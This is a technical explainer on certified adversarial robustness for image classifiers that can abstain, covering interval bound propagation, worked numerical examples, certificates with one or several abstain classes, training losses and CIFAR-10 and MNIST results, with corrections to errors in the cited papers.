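# Certified robustness for classifiers with several abstain or out-of-distribution classes

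## What a certificate promises when a classifier may refuse to answer

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Nearly all image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a raw score, called a logit, for each label and output the label with the highest logit. The K labels on the list are the network's ordinary classes. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove, not just test, that small changes to a picture cannot make such a network give a wrong answer. Some networks in this field also have abstain classes, which are extra outputs that don't correspond to any label. When an abstain class has the highest logit, the network refuses to classify the input.

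Refusing to answer can be useful for two kinds of input, adversarial examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, define adversarial examples as small perturbations of normal inputs that cause a classifier to give incorrect output. The change can be too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial examples remain a problem. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled commercial AI assistants from four companies with perturbations computed on freely available models. An OOD input belongs to none of the ordinary classes. For example, if a network that reads digits has only digit classes to choose from, it must label a photograph of a shoe as a digit.

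Laidlaw and Feizi point out that in many safety-critical uses, abstaining does less harm than giving a wrong output. For example, a program that reads medical scans can pass a doubtful one to a radiologist. The intuition that refusing is also easier than answering correctly has often been wrong. It rests on the idea that a network must recognize the cat in a tampered picture to label it, but only needs to detect the tampering to refuse it.

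### Detectors that passed their tests

A typical detector computes a score from the network's response, such as the probability of its top label, and rejects the input if the score looks abnormal. An attack aimed only at changing the label tends to produce an abnormal score, so the detector does well against it. But an attacker who knows how the score is computed can search for a perturbation that changes the label and keeps the score normal. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) reports that these adaptive attacks later broke most detection methods.

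In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four existing detectors on three image datasets, each time building the detector's own score into the attack. The detectors accepted between 97% and 100% of the adversarial images. Their new detector, a second network trained on attacks against itself, accepted 51% to 57%. This improvement depends on how one measures the perturbation. When the limit applied to the total change across the image instead of the change to each pixel, the new detector accepted about 95% on two of the three datasets.

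Testing has the same weakness when there is no detector. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the network's gradients step by step towards a mistake. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight on which PGD failed, even with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same permitted size that made the network classify the image as a two. A failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak, whereas a certificate covers every perturbation in a stated set.

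### From one allowed answer to several

The stated set is usually a ball around the original input x. Its size is the perturbation radius ε, and its shape depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the ball contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Researchers working on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, mostly use radii of 2/255 and 8/255. With the larger radius, each colour value can change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

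Write B(x, ε) for the ball, y for the correct label, and z_i for the logit of class i. The ordinary certificate requires, for every wrong class k:

min over x′ in B(x, ε) of [ z_y(x′) − z_k(x′) ] ≥ 0

The difference z_y − z_k is the lead of the correct label over k. If the smallest lead anywhere in the ball is not negative, k never overtakes y. (A lead of exactly zero is a tie. A strict inequality rules ties out, and they make no difference to the argument.)

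Now add M abstain classes, a1 to aM. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, count an input as verified if, for every wrong ordinary class k:

min over x′ in B(x, ε) of max( z_y − z_k, z_a1 − z_k, …, z_aM − z_k ) ≥ 0

This is enough. For any point x′ in the ball, let m be the highest logit there among y and the abstain classes. The condition for class k gives m ≥ z_k. Since m does not depend on k, it is at least as large as the logit of every wrong class, so the winner at x′ is y or an abstain class. Since x′ was arbitrary, this holds throughout the ball.

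Because the minimum is outside the maximum, the test is whether, at every point in the ball, at least one of the M + 1 allowed classes beats k. Different classes can beat k at different points, such as y near the original picture, a1 in one corner of the ball and a2 in another. Reversing the order would require a single class to beat k everywhere, which is a much stricter test.

### Three promises

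People use "certified" for guarantees that differ a good deal once a network can refuse.

**The label stays correct.** Every input in the ball gets the label y. To prove this for a network with abstain classes, the class k in the ordinary certificate must range over the abstain classes as well as the wrong labels. Otherwise, an abstain class could still score higher than y somewhere in the ball.

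The certificate with M abstain classes proves only that every input in the ball gets either the correct label y or a refusal. An attacker may still be able to make the network refuse to classify a stop sign, even if they cannot make it misread the sign.

**An OOD input stays rejected.** The ball surrounds an input that has no correct label, so y drops out of the formula. For every ordinary class k, the minimum over the ball of max(z_a1 − z_k, …, z_aM − z_k) must be at least 0. A proof about digits does not establish this, because a network that provably never mislabels a slightly altered digit may still classify a shoe as a seven.

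For an input with a correct label y, the correct-label radius is the distance within which a proof shows that the output stays y. The no-wrong-label radius is the distance within which a proof shows that the output is either y or an abstention. The no-wrong-label radius is never smaller than the correct-label radius, because any proof that the output is always y also proves that it is always y or an abstention. At distances between the two radii, an attacker may be able to force an abstention but cannot force a wrong label. If the network abstains on the original input, there is no correct-label radius, but the no-wrong-label radius can still be large.

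### Interval bound propagation

Each of these conditions involves a minimum over a ball. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that finding it exactly is NP-hard. Exact methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. The usual alternative is to compute a provable lower bound on the minimum. If the bound is at least 0, so is the minimum, and the condition holds. If the bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable or the bound may just be loose.

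The simplest method of this kind is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range:

1. Each input value starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε.
2. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b. The centre of the range passes through the layer as usual. The half-width is multiplied by |W|, the same matrix with every minus sign removed.
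3. A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. IBP applies it to the two ends of the range.
4. After the last hidden layer, IBP uses the ranges to bound the lead of y over k.

The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice, according to Gowal and colleagues.

Take an invented network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
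- z_y = 2·h1
- z_k = h1 + 2·h2 + 0.5

The original input, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.8, gives h1 = 1.8 and h2 = 0.2. Then z_y = 3.6 and z_k = 2.7, so the correct label leads by 0.9.

With ε = 0.2, x1 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x2 in [0.6, 1.0]. The sum x1 + x2 has centre 1.8 and half-width 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so it lies in [1.4, 2.2]. The difference x1 − x2 has centre 0.2 and the same half-width, because half-widths add even when the variables are subtracted, so it lies in [−0.2, 0.6]. ReLU leaves [1.4, 2.2] unchanged and cuts [−0.2, 0.6] to [0, 0.6].

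Bounding each logit separately gives z_y ≥ 2.8 and z_k ≤ 3.9, which only guarantees that the lead is at least −1.1. Gowal and colleagues get a tighter bound by subtracting the logits before bounding them. The lead is h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5, and its lowest value within the ranges is 1.4 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. This is still negative, so IBP cannot certify this input. The label is safe, however, because the true minimum of the lead is 0.1, at x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 0.6. IBP's bound is too low because it combines the lowest h1, which needs x1 = 0.8, with the highest h2, which needs x1 = 1.2, and no input has both.

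Suppose the network also has one abstain class, with z_a = h1 + 4·h2 − 0.3. On the original input z_a is 2.3, so y still wins there. The abstain class leads k by 2·h2 − 0.8, which is at least 0 when h2 is 0.4 or more. When h2 is below 0.4, y leads k by more than 1.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.1. These two cases cover every value of h2, so the same loose ranges that could not certify the label are now enough to prove that k never wins. The proof needs both classes, because within the ranges the worst lead over k is −0.3 for y and −0.8 for the abstain class.

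This network is small enough to solve exactly. Without the abstain class, the label stays correct up to a radius of 0.225. Adding the abstain class reduces this correct-label radius to 0.1625, because the abstain class scores higher than y at points where y previously had the highest score. The no-wrong-label radius with the abstain class is 0.35.

### Why depth loosens the bounds

In the example, IBP treated h1 and h2 as independent, although both depend on x1. It does the same kind of thing at each further layer. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses the resulting loss of precision in networks without ReLU units, where the exact range is easy to compute. One multiplies all the weight matrices together and then takes the absolute value of each entry, so positive and negative contributions can cancel first. IBP takes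 absolute values at every layer, which prevents this cancellation.

The first layer of the invented network maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Applying it twice gives (2·x1, 2·x2), which has a true half-width of 2ε, but IBP doubles the half-width at each step and arrives at 4ε. After ten steps, the true half-width is 32ε and the IBP figure is 1,024ε. Mao and colleagues prove that in freshly initialised linear networks, the ratio of the true range to the IBP range shrinks exponentially with depth. An extra layer could merge several abstain classes into one, but Baharlouei and colleagues keep them separate, partly because that layer would loosen the bounds.

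IBP is crude, but it has survived because networks can adapt to it during training. Gowal and colleagues found that a network trained to do well on its own IBP bounds adapts until those bounds become tight. Mao and colleagues later confirmed this and traced the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures to the same adaptation. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best certified training methods still rely on IBP. After training, researchers usually check the network with a slower method that gives tighter bounds, such as beta-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound, a systematic splitting of the problem into easier cases. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the networks that one training method produced for one dataset and radius.

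### Counting errors

A certificate applies to a single input, and checking it requires the correct label. Researchers therefore compute certificates on a labeled test set and report the share of inputs that are certified. This share is an estimate for new inputs and does not guarantee anything about any particular one.

Standard error is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network does not label correctly, and abstentions count as errors here. Verified error is the share of test inputs for which the certificate fails, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which certificate was used.

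Verified error remains high for the ordinary certificate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 67.96% in 2018. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 64.16%, with 46.31% error on unperturbed images. Its verified error is the lowest among the ReLU networks it compares, but SortNet, which has a specialised architecture, reaches 59.61%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Since roughly 60% of images still lack a certificate at this radius, there is good reason to ask whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve.

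Verified error is an upper limit on the error an attacker can cause. Gowal and colleagues, for example, counted a picture as a failure whenever their solvers ran out of time. Verified error can therefore be much higher than the error found by actual attacks. Melis and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network, without certification in mind, that withstood a strong set of attacks at 8/255 on 42% of pictures, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within its limit of 1,000 seconds. Every training method can also be tuned to trade standard error against verified error, so comparing single results can favour whichever method was tuned to a better compromise. Kaulen and colleagues found that tuning on the test set, which is common in this field, makes results look better than they are.

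A network with abstain classes can have a verified error of 0% and still be useless. If it abstains on every input, it never gives a wrong label at any radius, so its no-wrong-label certificate trivially succeeds on every input.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure that closes this loophole. Robust risk with detection counts an input as a failure if the network does not label the original correctly, or if any perturbed version in the ball gets a label other than y. The network may refuse perturbed inputs but not the original. (Tramèr needs the measure for a theorem: a detector that is robust at ε implies a classifier that is robust at ε/2, if one ignores computing time.)

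| Measure | An input counts as a failure if | Score of a network that always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | the original does not get label y | 100% |
| Verified error, label stays correct | no proof that the whole ball gets y | 100% |
| Verified error, label is never wrong | no proof that the whole ball gets y or an abstention | 0% |
| Robust risk with detection | the original does not get y, or some point in the ball gets a wrong label | 100% |

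Less extreme versions of the same trick are harder to spot, since any network can lower its no-wrong-label error by refusing more often. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, in two-class problems, an abstain option can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unperturbed inputs, however the designer chooses the region of refusal. Refusals can also distort experiments. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which tests whether certified classifiers protect private data, requires the classifier to return a label whenever it is attacked, because otherwise an attack might fail only because it received no answer.

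So a no-wrong-label figure should be reported with the standard error. Robust risk with detection has the advantage of combining the two requirements for each input. However, it does not penalize a network that labels the original picture correctly but refuses the same picture when one pixel is a shade brighter.

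## One learned abstain class: the network of Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter

A certificate can serve as a detector even when the network has no abstain class, and Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used one this way in 2018. Their method, which Baharlouei and colleagues group with IBP, searches a larger set of outputs than a ball of inputs can produce, because the larger set is easier to search.

For each input, the detector tries to prove that every point within ε of it gets the same label as the input, and it flags the input if the proof fails. Suppose an attacker starts from an input x and finds an x′ within ε of it that gets a different label. Then the ball of radius ε around x′ contains x, so it contains two labels and no valid proof exists for x′. The detector therefore flags every adversarial example of this size without needing the correct label. It also flags some harmless inputs, either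 because they lie near a boundary between labels or because the bound is too loose.

The number of false alarms depends on the network's verified error. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Wong and Kolter reached a verified error below 8.4% at a radius of 0.1, so their detector would flag fewer than 8.4% of unaltered digits. A plain IBP network for CIFAR-10 has a verified error of 68.44% at 8/255, so the same rule could flag as many as 68% of unaltered photographs.

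### Learning where to refuse

In Laidlaw and Feizi's method, the network learns during training where to refuse. It is trained to minimise natural error + λ × adversarial error. Natural error is the same as standard error, and adversarial error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within ε produces a wrong label without triggering a refusal. A larger λ suits uses in which a refusal does little harm.

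As a baseline, Laidlaw and Feizi first tried a rule based on distance. They took a classifier trained to resist attacks and had it refuse every input within a distance γ of a decision boundary, where the label changes. An attacker must then push an input across the boundary and a further γ beyond it. Let F(t) be the share of inputs that the original classifier either mislabels or labels correctly but that lie less than t from a boundary. For γ up to ε, they prove that the natural error is F(γ) and the adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ). With ε = 8/255 and γ = 2/255, for example, the classifier refuses inputs within 2/255 of a boundary, and an attacker can succeed only on inputs that lie within 6/255 of a boundary or that the original classifier already mislabels. On CIFAR-10, a small γ lowered adversarial error by more than it raised natural error.

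This would be a certificate if anyone could compute the distance to the boundary, but that is generally infeasible in a deep network. Laidlaw and Feizi instead attacked each incoming input and refused it if the attack changed its label within γ. If the attack is too weak, the classifier accepts inputs it should refuse.

Their main method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains an abstain class together with the ordinary classes. An adversarial example must then get a wrong label and also avoid the abstain class, so they built six new attacks designed to do both. CARL gave lower natural and adversarial error than the distance rule. One explanation they offer is that an abstain region can fill the space between the balls around training pictures of different classes, so the boundary can be simpler than one that has to weave between them. CARL networks also usually abstained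 on pictures of pure noise. The adversarial errors were measured with those six attacks, and a stronger attack could raise them.

### An eleventh output

Like Laidlaw and Feizi, Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained an abstain class jointly with the labels, but they used interval bounds instead of attacks. Their CIFAR-10 network, which Baharlouei and colleagues later reused, has four convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 512 neurons and an output layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 neurons plus a constant, so adding an abstain class to the ten ordinary classes adds 513 parameters and doesn't change the earlier layers.

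With a single abstain class a, the no-wrong-label condition for each wrong label k is:

min over x′ in B(x, ε) of max( z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k ) ≥ 0

A CIFAR-10 image has nine wrong labels, so the certificate consists of nine such conditions. Plain IBP cannot check them directly because it bounds one lead at a time. Bounding the two leads separately and keeping the better result is too strict. In the invented network of the previous section, the separate bounds are −0.3 for y and −0.8 for the abstain class. Both are negative, so the proof would fail even though k never wins.

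### Finding the mixing weight

The solution is to bound a mixture of the two leads. Choose a mixing weight η between 0 and 1 and form:

(1 − η)·(z_y − z_k) + η·(z_a − z_k)

A weighted average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one, so if the mixture is at least 0 throughout the ball, the maximum is too. The mixture is also a single weighted sum of the last hidden neurons, which IBP can bound from below by using the lower end of each neuron's range if its weight is positive and the upper end if its weight is negative. Every η gives a valid lower bound, so the task is to find the η that gives the highest bound.

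In the invented network, y leads k by h1 − 2·h2 − 0.5 and the abstain class leads k by 2·h2 − 0.8. The mixture is

(1 − η)·h1 + (4η − 2)·h2 − 0.5 − 0.3η

where h1 lies in [1.4, 2.2] and h2 in [0, 0.6]. The weight on h1 is never negative, so h1 takes the value 1.4. The weight on h2 changes sign at η = 0.5. Below that, h2 takes the value 0.6 and the bound is −0.3 + 0.7η. Above it, h2 takes the value 0 and the bound is 0.9 − 1.7η. The two lines meet at η = 0.5, where the bound reaches its highest value, 0.05. This is above 0, so k never wins.

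A larger network works the same way. As η goes from 0 to 1, each neuron's weight in the mixture changes at a constant rate, so it changes sign at most once. Between sign changes the bound is a straight line in η, so its highest value is at a sign change or at an end of the range. A program can sort the sign changes and make a small correction to the sum at each one instead of recomputing it. Baharlouei and colleagues give the running time of this exact method as order n log n, where n is the width of the last hidden layer. For 512 neurons, that is roughly 4,600 steps per wrong label, far fewer than the millions of multiplications in the convolutional layers.

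Setting η = 0 gives the plain IBP bound on y's lead over k. So for a fixed network, the best mixture's bound against a wrong label is at least as good as plain IBP's.

Mixing also adds no looseness to the bound. Within the ranges for h1 and h2, the larger of the two leads does fall to 0.05, at h1 = 1.4 and h2 = 0.425. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the bound from the best η matches this minimum for any network, because the mixture is linear in the neurons and in η, and the ranges form a box. The remaining looseness comes from the IBP ranges. In the invented network, the true minimum of the larger lead over the ball is 0.2, at x1 = 1.1 and x2 = 0.6.

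### The training loss

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which for label y is −log( e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_i) ), with the sum running over all classes. It is near 0 when y's logit is far above the others. Sheikholeslami and colleagues minimise a total of three terms:

L_robust + λ1 · L_robust-or-abstain + λ2 · L_natural

- L_robust is the highest cross-entropy that the correct label reaches anywhere in the ball. Abstaining does nothing to lower it.
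- L_robust-or-abstain takes, at each point in the ball, the smaller of the loss for the correct label and the loss for the abstain class. The term is the highest value that this smaller loss reaches in the ball.
- L_natural is the cross-entropy of the correct label on the unperturbed picture.

A network that abstained on everything would bring the second term close to 0, but the other two terms would be high because they are low only when the network gives the correct label. Raising λ1 puts more weight on avoiding wrong labels, whether by abstaining or by labelling correctly, while raising λ2 puts more weight on labelling unperturbed pictures correctly. If λ1 is 0, abstaining does not reduce the loss.

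Baharlouei and colleagues use the same three terms, but they write that a larger λ2 makes the network more robust and lowers its standard accuracy. The formula implies the opposite, so their description of the experiments probably uses a different convention for the weights.

Neither worst-case term is computable exactly, so training minimises upper bounds on them, obtained with IBP. For the robust-or-abstain term, let b_k be the best mixture bound against the wrong label k. The loss for one input is then:

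log( 1 + Σ over k ≠ y of e^(−b_k) )

The invented network has only one wrong label. The plain bound of −0.3 gives a loss of 0.85, and the mixture bound of 0.05 lowers it to 0.67.

Baharlouei and colleagues leave the abstain class out of this sum so that training penalizes abstaining less than mislabelling. Ordinary cross-entropy would include e^(z_a) in the denominator, so a high abstain logit would raise the loss of the correct label just as a high logit for a wrong label does, and training would push both down. The omission does not directly change the output, since the network still predicts the class with the highest logit.

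The omission also matters for the mathematics. Baharlouei and colleagues state that the formula above is an upper bound on the version of the loss that uses ordinary cross-entropy, which is not true in general. If y and the abstain class have equal scores, far above those of every wrong label, ordinary cross-entropy is log 2 for each, about 0.69, while the formula gives almost 0. The bound does hold for the losses used in their proof, in which y and the abstain class do not compete with each other. The certificate does not depend on the loss, so this mistake does not affect the verified errors.

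### Results on CIFAR-10

Baharlouei and colleagues compare the 2021 network with plain IBP and with IBP-CROWN, which tightens IBP with linear bounds. The training radii, 8.8/255 and 17.8/255, were slightly larger than the test radii.

| Test radius | Network | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Plain IBP | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | IBP-CROWN | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| 8/255 | One abstain class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
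| 16/255 | Plain IBP | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | IBP-CROWN | 66.06% | 76.80% |
| 16/255 | One abstain class | 66.37% | 67.92% |

The verified errors refer to different guarantees. For plain IBP and IBP-CROWN, the guarantee is that the label stays correct, while the network with an abstain class is guaranteed either to give the correct label or to abstain.

At 8/255, adding the abstain class lowers verified error by 4.81 percentage points compared with plain IBP, but raises standard error by 5.09. On the 10,000 test photographs, that means 481 more certificates and 509 fewer correct labels.

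Tighter verification of the plain IBP network could not have closed the gap. A PGD attack succeeded against that network on 65.23% of pictures, so its verified error could not have been lower than that, and the abstaining network's is 63.63%. Better training has since nearly closed the gap. The ReLU network that Melis and colleagues trained in 2026 provides the stronger guarantee with a verified error within 0.53 points of the abstaining network's, and its standard error is more than nine points lower. At this radius, there is now little reason to choose the 2021 network, although newer training methods might also improve networks with an abstain class.

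The case for abstaining is better at 16/255, where the abstaining network's verified error is 10.20 points lower than plain IBP's and its standard error is 2.60 points lower. A likely reason is that requiring the correct label throughout such a large ball damages the network's ordinary accuracy, and the option to abstain relaxes that requirement. The lower standard error alone is weak evidence for abstention, since IBP-CROWN has a slightly lower standard error, 66.06%, without any abstain class. But IBP-CROWN's verified error is 8.88 points higher than the abstaining network's.

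This improvement in both errors doesn't contradict the trade-off that Al Makdah and colleagues proved for two-class problems. Their theorem is about the choice of abstain region, whereas the two networks here were trained separately and also differ in how they label pictures. Al Makdah and colleagues also found the trade-off numerically on MNIST with all ten digits.

Even at 16/255, the network labels only 33.63% of unperturbed photographs correctly. It has a certificate for 32.08%, but these may not be the same pictures, because a picture can also be certified when the network refuses to label the unperturbed version. The share that is both correctly labelled and certified is therefore at most 32.08%. Separate figures for wrong labels and refusals would help to narrow this down, but the comparison by Baharlouei and colleagues gives only their total, the standard error.

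### Results on MNIST

Baharlouei and colleagues report that the 2021 network has a standard error of 4.74% on MNIST and a PGD success rate of 4.15% at a radius of 0.4. The corresponding figures for plain IBP are 2.27% and 6.68%. The abstain class roughly doubles the standard error and lowers the PGD success rate by about 2.5 percentage points.

The 4.15% may be a verified error rather than a PGD success rate. In the matching comparison for CIFAR-10, Baharlouei and colleagues list 63.63% as the PGD success rate of the 2021 network, but Sheikholeslami and colleagues report the same figure as its provable error. Either way, a digit that the network mislabels before any attack should count as a failure. At most 4.15% of unaltered digits can then have a wrong label, so the network must have refused at least 0.59% of them, or 59 of the 10,000 in the test set.

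## Several abstain classes: how the certificate is computed

With a single abstain class, one extra logit must outscore the wrong labels on every perturbed picture where the correct label does not. Baharlouei and colleagues argue that one class may not be enough, because adversarial versions of a picture can vary too much. They illustrate the problem with a classifier whose inputs are single numbers. A third of the inputs are genuine and cluster around 0. The rest are adversarial, half clustered around −10 and half around +10. Within each cluster, the density falls off exponentially with distance from the centre.

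The classifier has one ordinary class, for genuine inputs. It has no hidden layer, so each logit is a weight times x plus a constant. With one abstain class, the difference between the two logits is also linear in x and crosses zero at most once, so the classifier has at most one threshold and accepts everything on one side of it. Baharlouei and colleagues place the threshold at 5. Their classifier rejects nearly all of the cluster at +10 but accepts nearly all of the cluster at −10, and errs on about 33.6% of inputs. A classifier that rejects everything does slightly better, because it errs only on the genuine inputs, which make up 33.3% of the total, although Baharlouei and colleagues describe their result as the best possible with one abstain class.

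A second abstain class allows a second threshold. Suppose that, for an input x, the genuine class has a constant logit of 5 and the two abstain classes have logits x and −x. The higher abstain logit is then |x|, so the classifier accepts x only if it lies between −5 and 5. It wrongly rejects 0.67% of genuine inputs and wrongly accepts 0.34% of adversarial ones, for an overall error rate of about 0.45%.

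The adversarial inputs in this example come from a fixed distribution, but a certificate has to cover the worst perturbation. An attacker who could choose any input would pick one between −5 and 5, which the classifier would accept. A hidden layer would also make the second abstain class unnecessary, since two ReLU units can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and a single abstain class can use the sum as its logit.

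In a deep network, the example applies to the output layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons plus a constant. The values of these neurons are the coordinates of a point in space, and a wrong label k has a higher logit than a given other class on one side of a flat boundary. To cause a wrong label, k must have a higher logit than the correct label and all M abstain classes, so its region is the overlap of M + 1 such sides. Each further abstain class can cut another piece off this region from a new direction, but training can also leave several abstain classes as copies of one another.

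### From a maximum to a weighted average

The allowed classes are a0 to aM, where a0 is the correct label y. For a wrong label k, d_m is the lead of class a_m over k. The no-wrong-label certificate requires the minimum of max(d_0, …, d_M) over the ball to be at least 0 for every wrong label k.

Theorem 1 of Baharlouei and colleagues replaces this condition with one that a program can check. The derivation has three steps.

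1. **Write the maximum as a weighted average.** Give each class a weight η_m, where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The average η_0·d_0 + … + η_M·d_M never exceeds the largest lead, and it equals the largest lead when that class has all the weight. The maximum is therefore the highest value that the average can reach. (The set of permitted weights is a simplex, which for three classes is a triangle.)
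2. **Choose the weights first.** So far, the weights may be different at every point in the ball. If one set of weights has to serve the whole ball, the result can fall but cannot rise, so it is still a valid lower bound.
3. **Replace the ball with a box.** IBP gives a range for every neuron in the last hidden layer. Every perturbed input produces hidden values inside these ranges, so the minimum over the whole box is no higher than the minimum over the ball.

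The certificate therefore succeeds if, for every wrong label k:

max over η of [ min over h in the box of η_0·d_0(h) + … + η_M·d_M(h) ] ≥ 0

The signs printed in condition (10) and step 5 of Algorithm 1 contradict the paper's proof, so the formulas here follow the proof.

Step 2 does not weaken the bound over a box, even though the reason for having several abstain classes is that different ones can win at different points. The minimax theorem, which the previous section used for one abstain class, holds for any number of them. The box and the region where k wins are both convex, so if they do not overlap, a flat boundary separates them. Some set of weights describes such a boundary, making the average at least 0 throughout the box and negative wherever k wins. Since a weight can be 0, adding an abstain class to a fixed network never lowers the bound.

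The published proof uses an intermediate box around the logits. This box is looser than the hidden-layer box because it bounds each logit separately and ignores the neurons the logits share. The theorem still holds with the hidden-layer box, since step 3 only requires the hidden values to lie inside it.

### Finding the weights

For fixed weights, the inner minimum is as easy to find as with one abstain class, because the sign of each neuron's coefficient determines which end of its range the neuron takes.

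The outer maximum is harder. The exact method for one abstain class has only a single weight to vary, but with several abstain classes there is no single line to search along. A linear-programming solver could find the best weights, but training would have to call it for every wrong label of every picture, again and again. Algorithm 1 of Baharlouei and colleagues improves the weights step by step instead. With the signs corrected, it works as follows:

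1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the point in the box where the average of the leads is lowest.
3. Compute the lead of each allowed class over k at that point.
4. Multiply each weight η_m by e^(2ν·d_m), where ν is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the bound reaches 0 or the time runs out, and keep the best bound found.

Classes that score higher than k at the current worst point gain weight, and those that score lower lose weight. The worst point may then move elsewhere in the box, where other classes score higher than k and gain weight.

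The published algorithm starts with all the weight on y and none on the abstain classes. Its update multiplies the weights, so those of the abstain classes would stay at 0. The update also omits the constants in the logits, which should be included in the leads.

Take a network with one hidden value z between −1 and 1 and these logits:

- z_y = −1
- z_k = 0
- z_a1 = z + 0.2
- z_a2 = −z + 0.2

The correct label always scores 1 below k. The first abstain class, a1, scores 0.8 below k at z = −1, and the second, a2, scores 0.8 below k at z = 1, so no single class beats k throughout the range. But if a1 and a2 each have a weight of ½, the z terms cancel and their average lead over k is 0.2 everywhere, so the certificate succeeds.

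For general weights, the bound in this example is 0.2 − 1.2·η_0 − |η_1 − η_2|. It is highest when y has no weight and the abstain classes have equal weights. With 2ν = 0.1, the algorithm approaches this solution as follows:

| Updates | Weight of y | Weight of a1 | Weight of a2 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.200 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.312 | 0.382 | −0.237 |
| 2 | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.359 | −0.139 |
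| 4 | 0.236 | 0.382 | 0.382 | −0.084 |
| 8 | 0.161 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.007 |

The first update makes the bound worse. The worst point is then z = −1, where a2 has the highest lead, so a2 gains weight and the worst point moves to z = 1. The second update restores the balance between a1 and a2, and y loses weight in both updates. After eight updates the bound is above 0, so the algorithm can stop before reaching the best possible bound of 0.2. Stopping early cannot produce a false proof, because every set of weights gives a valid bound, but it can miss a proof that further updates would find.

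Baharlouei and colleagues say in one place that the number of updates needed to come within a tolerance t of the best bound grows as 1/√t, and in another that it grows as 1/t. Both rates look optimistic, because the bound has kinks where the worst point jumps. For functions with kinks, the standard guarantee for this kind of update is a number of updates that grows as 1/t².

They also conclude that, with one abstain class, their method takes almost the same amount of computation as the exact one. But they compare their number of updates with the exact method's number of elementary steps. With 512 hidden neurons and their suggested tolerance of about 1/512, even the 1/t figure means 512 updates. Each update goes through all 512 neurons for both allowed classes, so the total is about half a million multiplications, compared with roughly 4,600 steps for the exact method. The exact method is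 clearly better for one abstain class. The advantage of the new method is that it works for any M, and its computation per update grows only in proportion to the number of allowed classes.

### Merging the abstain classes in an extra layer

A network with several abstain classes can be rewritten as a network with one by adding a layer that outputs the highest abstain logit as the logit of a single abstain class. The new network abstains on exactly the same inputs as the original. The method for one abstain class then applies, but the rewriting can cause the robustness proof to fail.

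In the example, the merged logit is max(z + 0.2, −z + 0.2), which equals |z| + 0.2 and never falls below 0.2. IBP first computes a range for each abstain logit, and both ranges run from −0.8 to 1.2. When it reaches the new layer, it has only these ranges to work with. Nothing in them rules out that both logits are −0.8 at once, so the lower bound on the maximum is −0.8. The correct label's lead is −1, so mixing it in cannot help, and certification fails. (The box around the logits in the published proof gives −0.8 here for the same reason.)

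How much the extra layer loses depends on how it computes the maximum. For any θ between 0 and 1, ReLU units can use this identity:

max(a1, a2) = θ·a1 + (1 − θ)·a2 + (1 − θ)·ReLU(a1 − a2) + θ·ReLU(a2 − a1)

If the IBP bounds do not determine which logit is higher, the lower bound for both ReLU terms is 0. Only the average of a1 and a2, with weights θ and 1 − θ, then contributes to the bound. With θ = ½, the merged network in the example also reaches 0.2 if the average is bounded as one quantity. But the extra layer uses the same fixed θ for every input and wrong label, whereas Theorem 1 allows different weights for each input and wrong label.

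Baharlouei and colleagues compared the two designs on 400 points in a plane, with a perturbation radius of 1. The first network has two layers and two abstain classes. The second is equivalent but has a third layer that merges the two abstain classes.

| IBP result on 400 points | Two layers, two abstain classes | Three layers, one abstain class |
|---|---|---|
| Verified by an abstain class | 14 | 8 |
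| Not verified | 13 | 21 |

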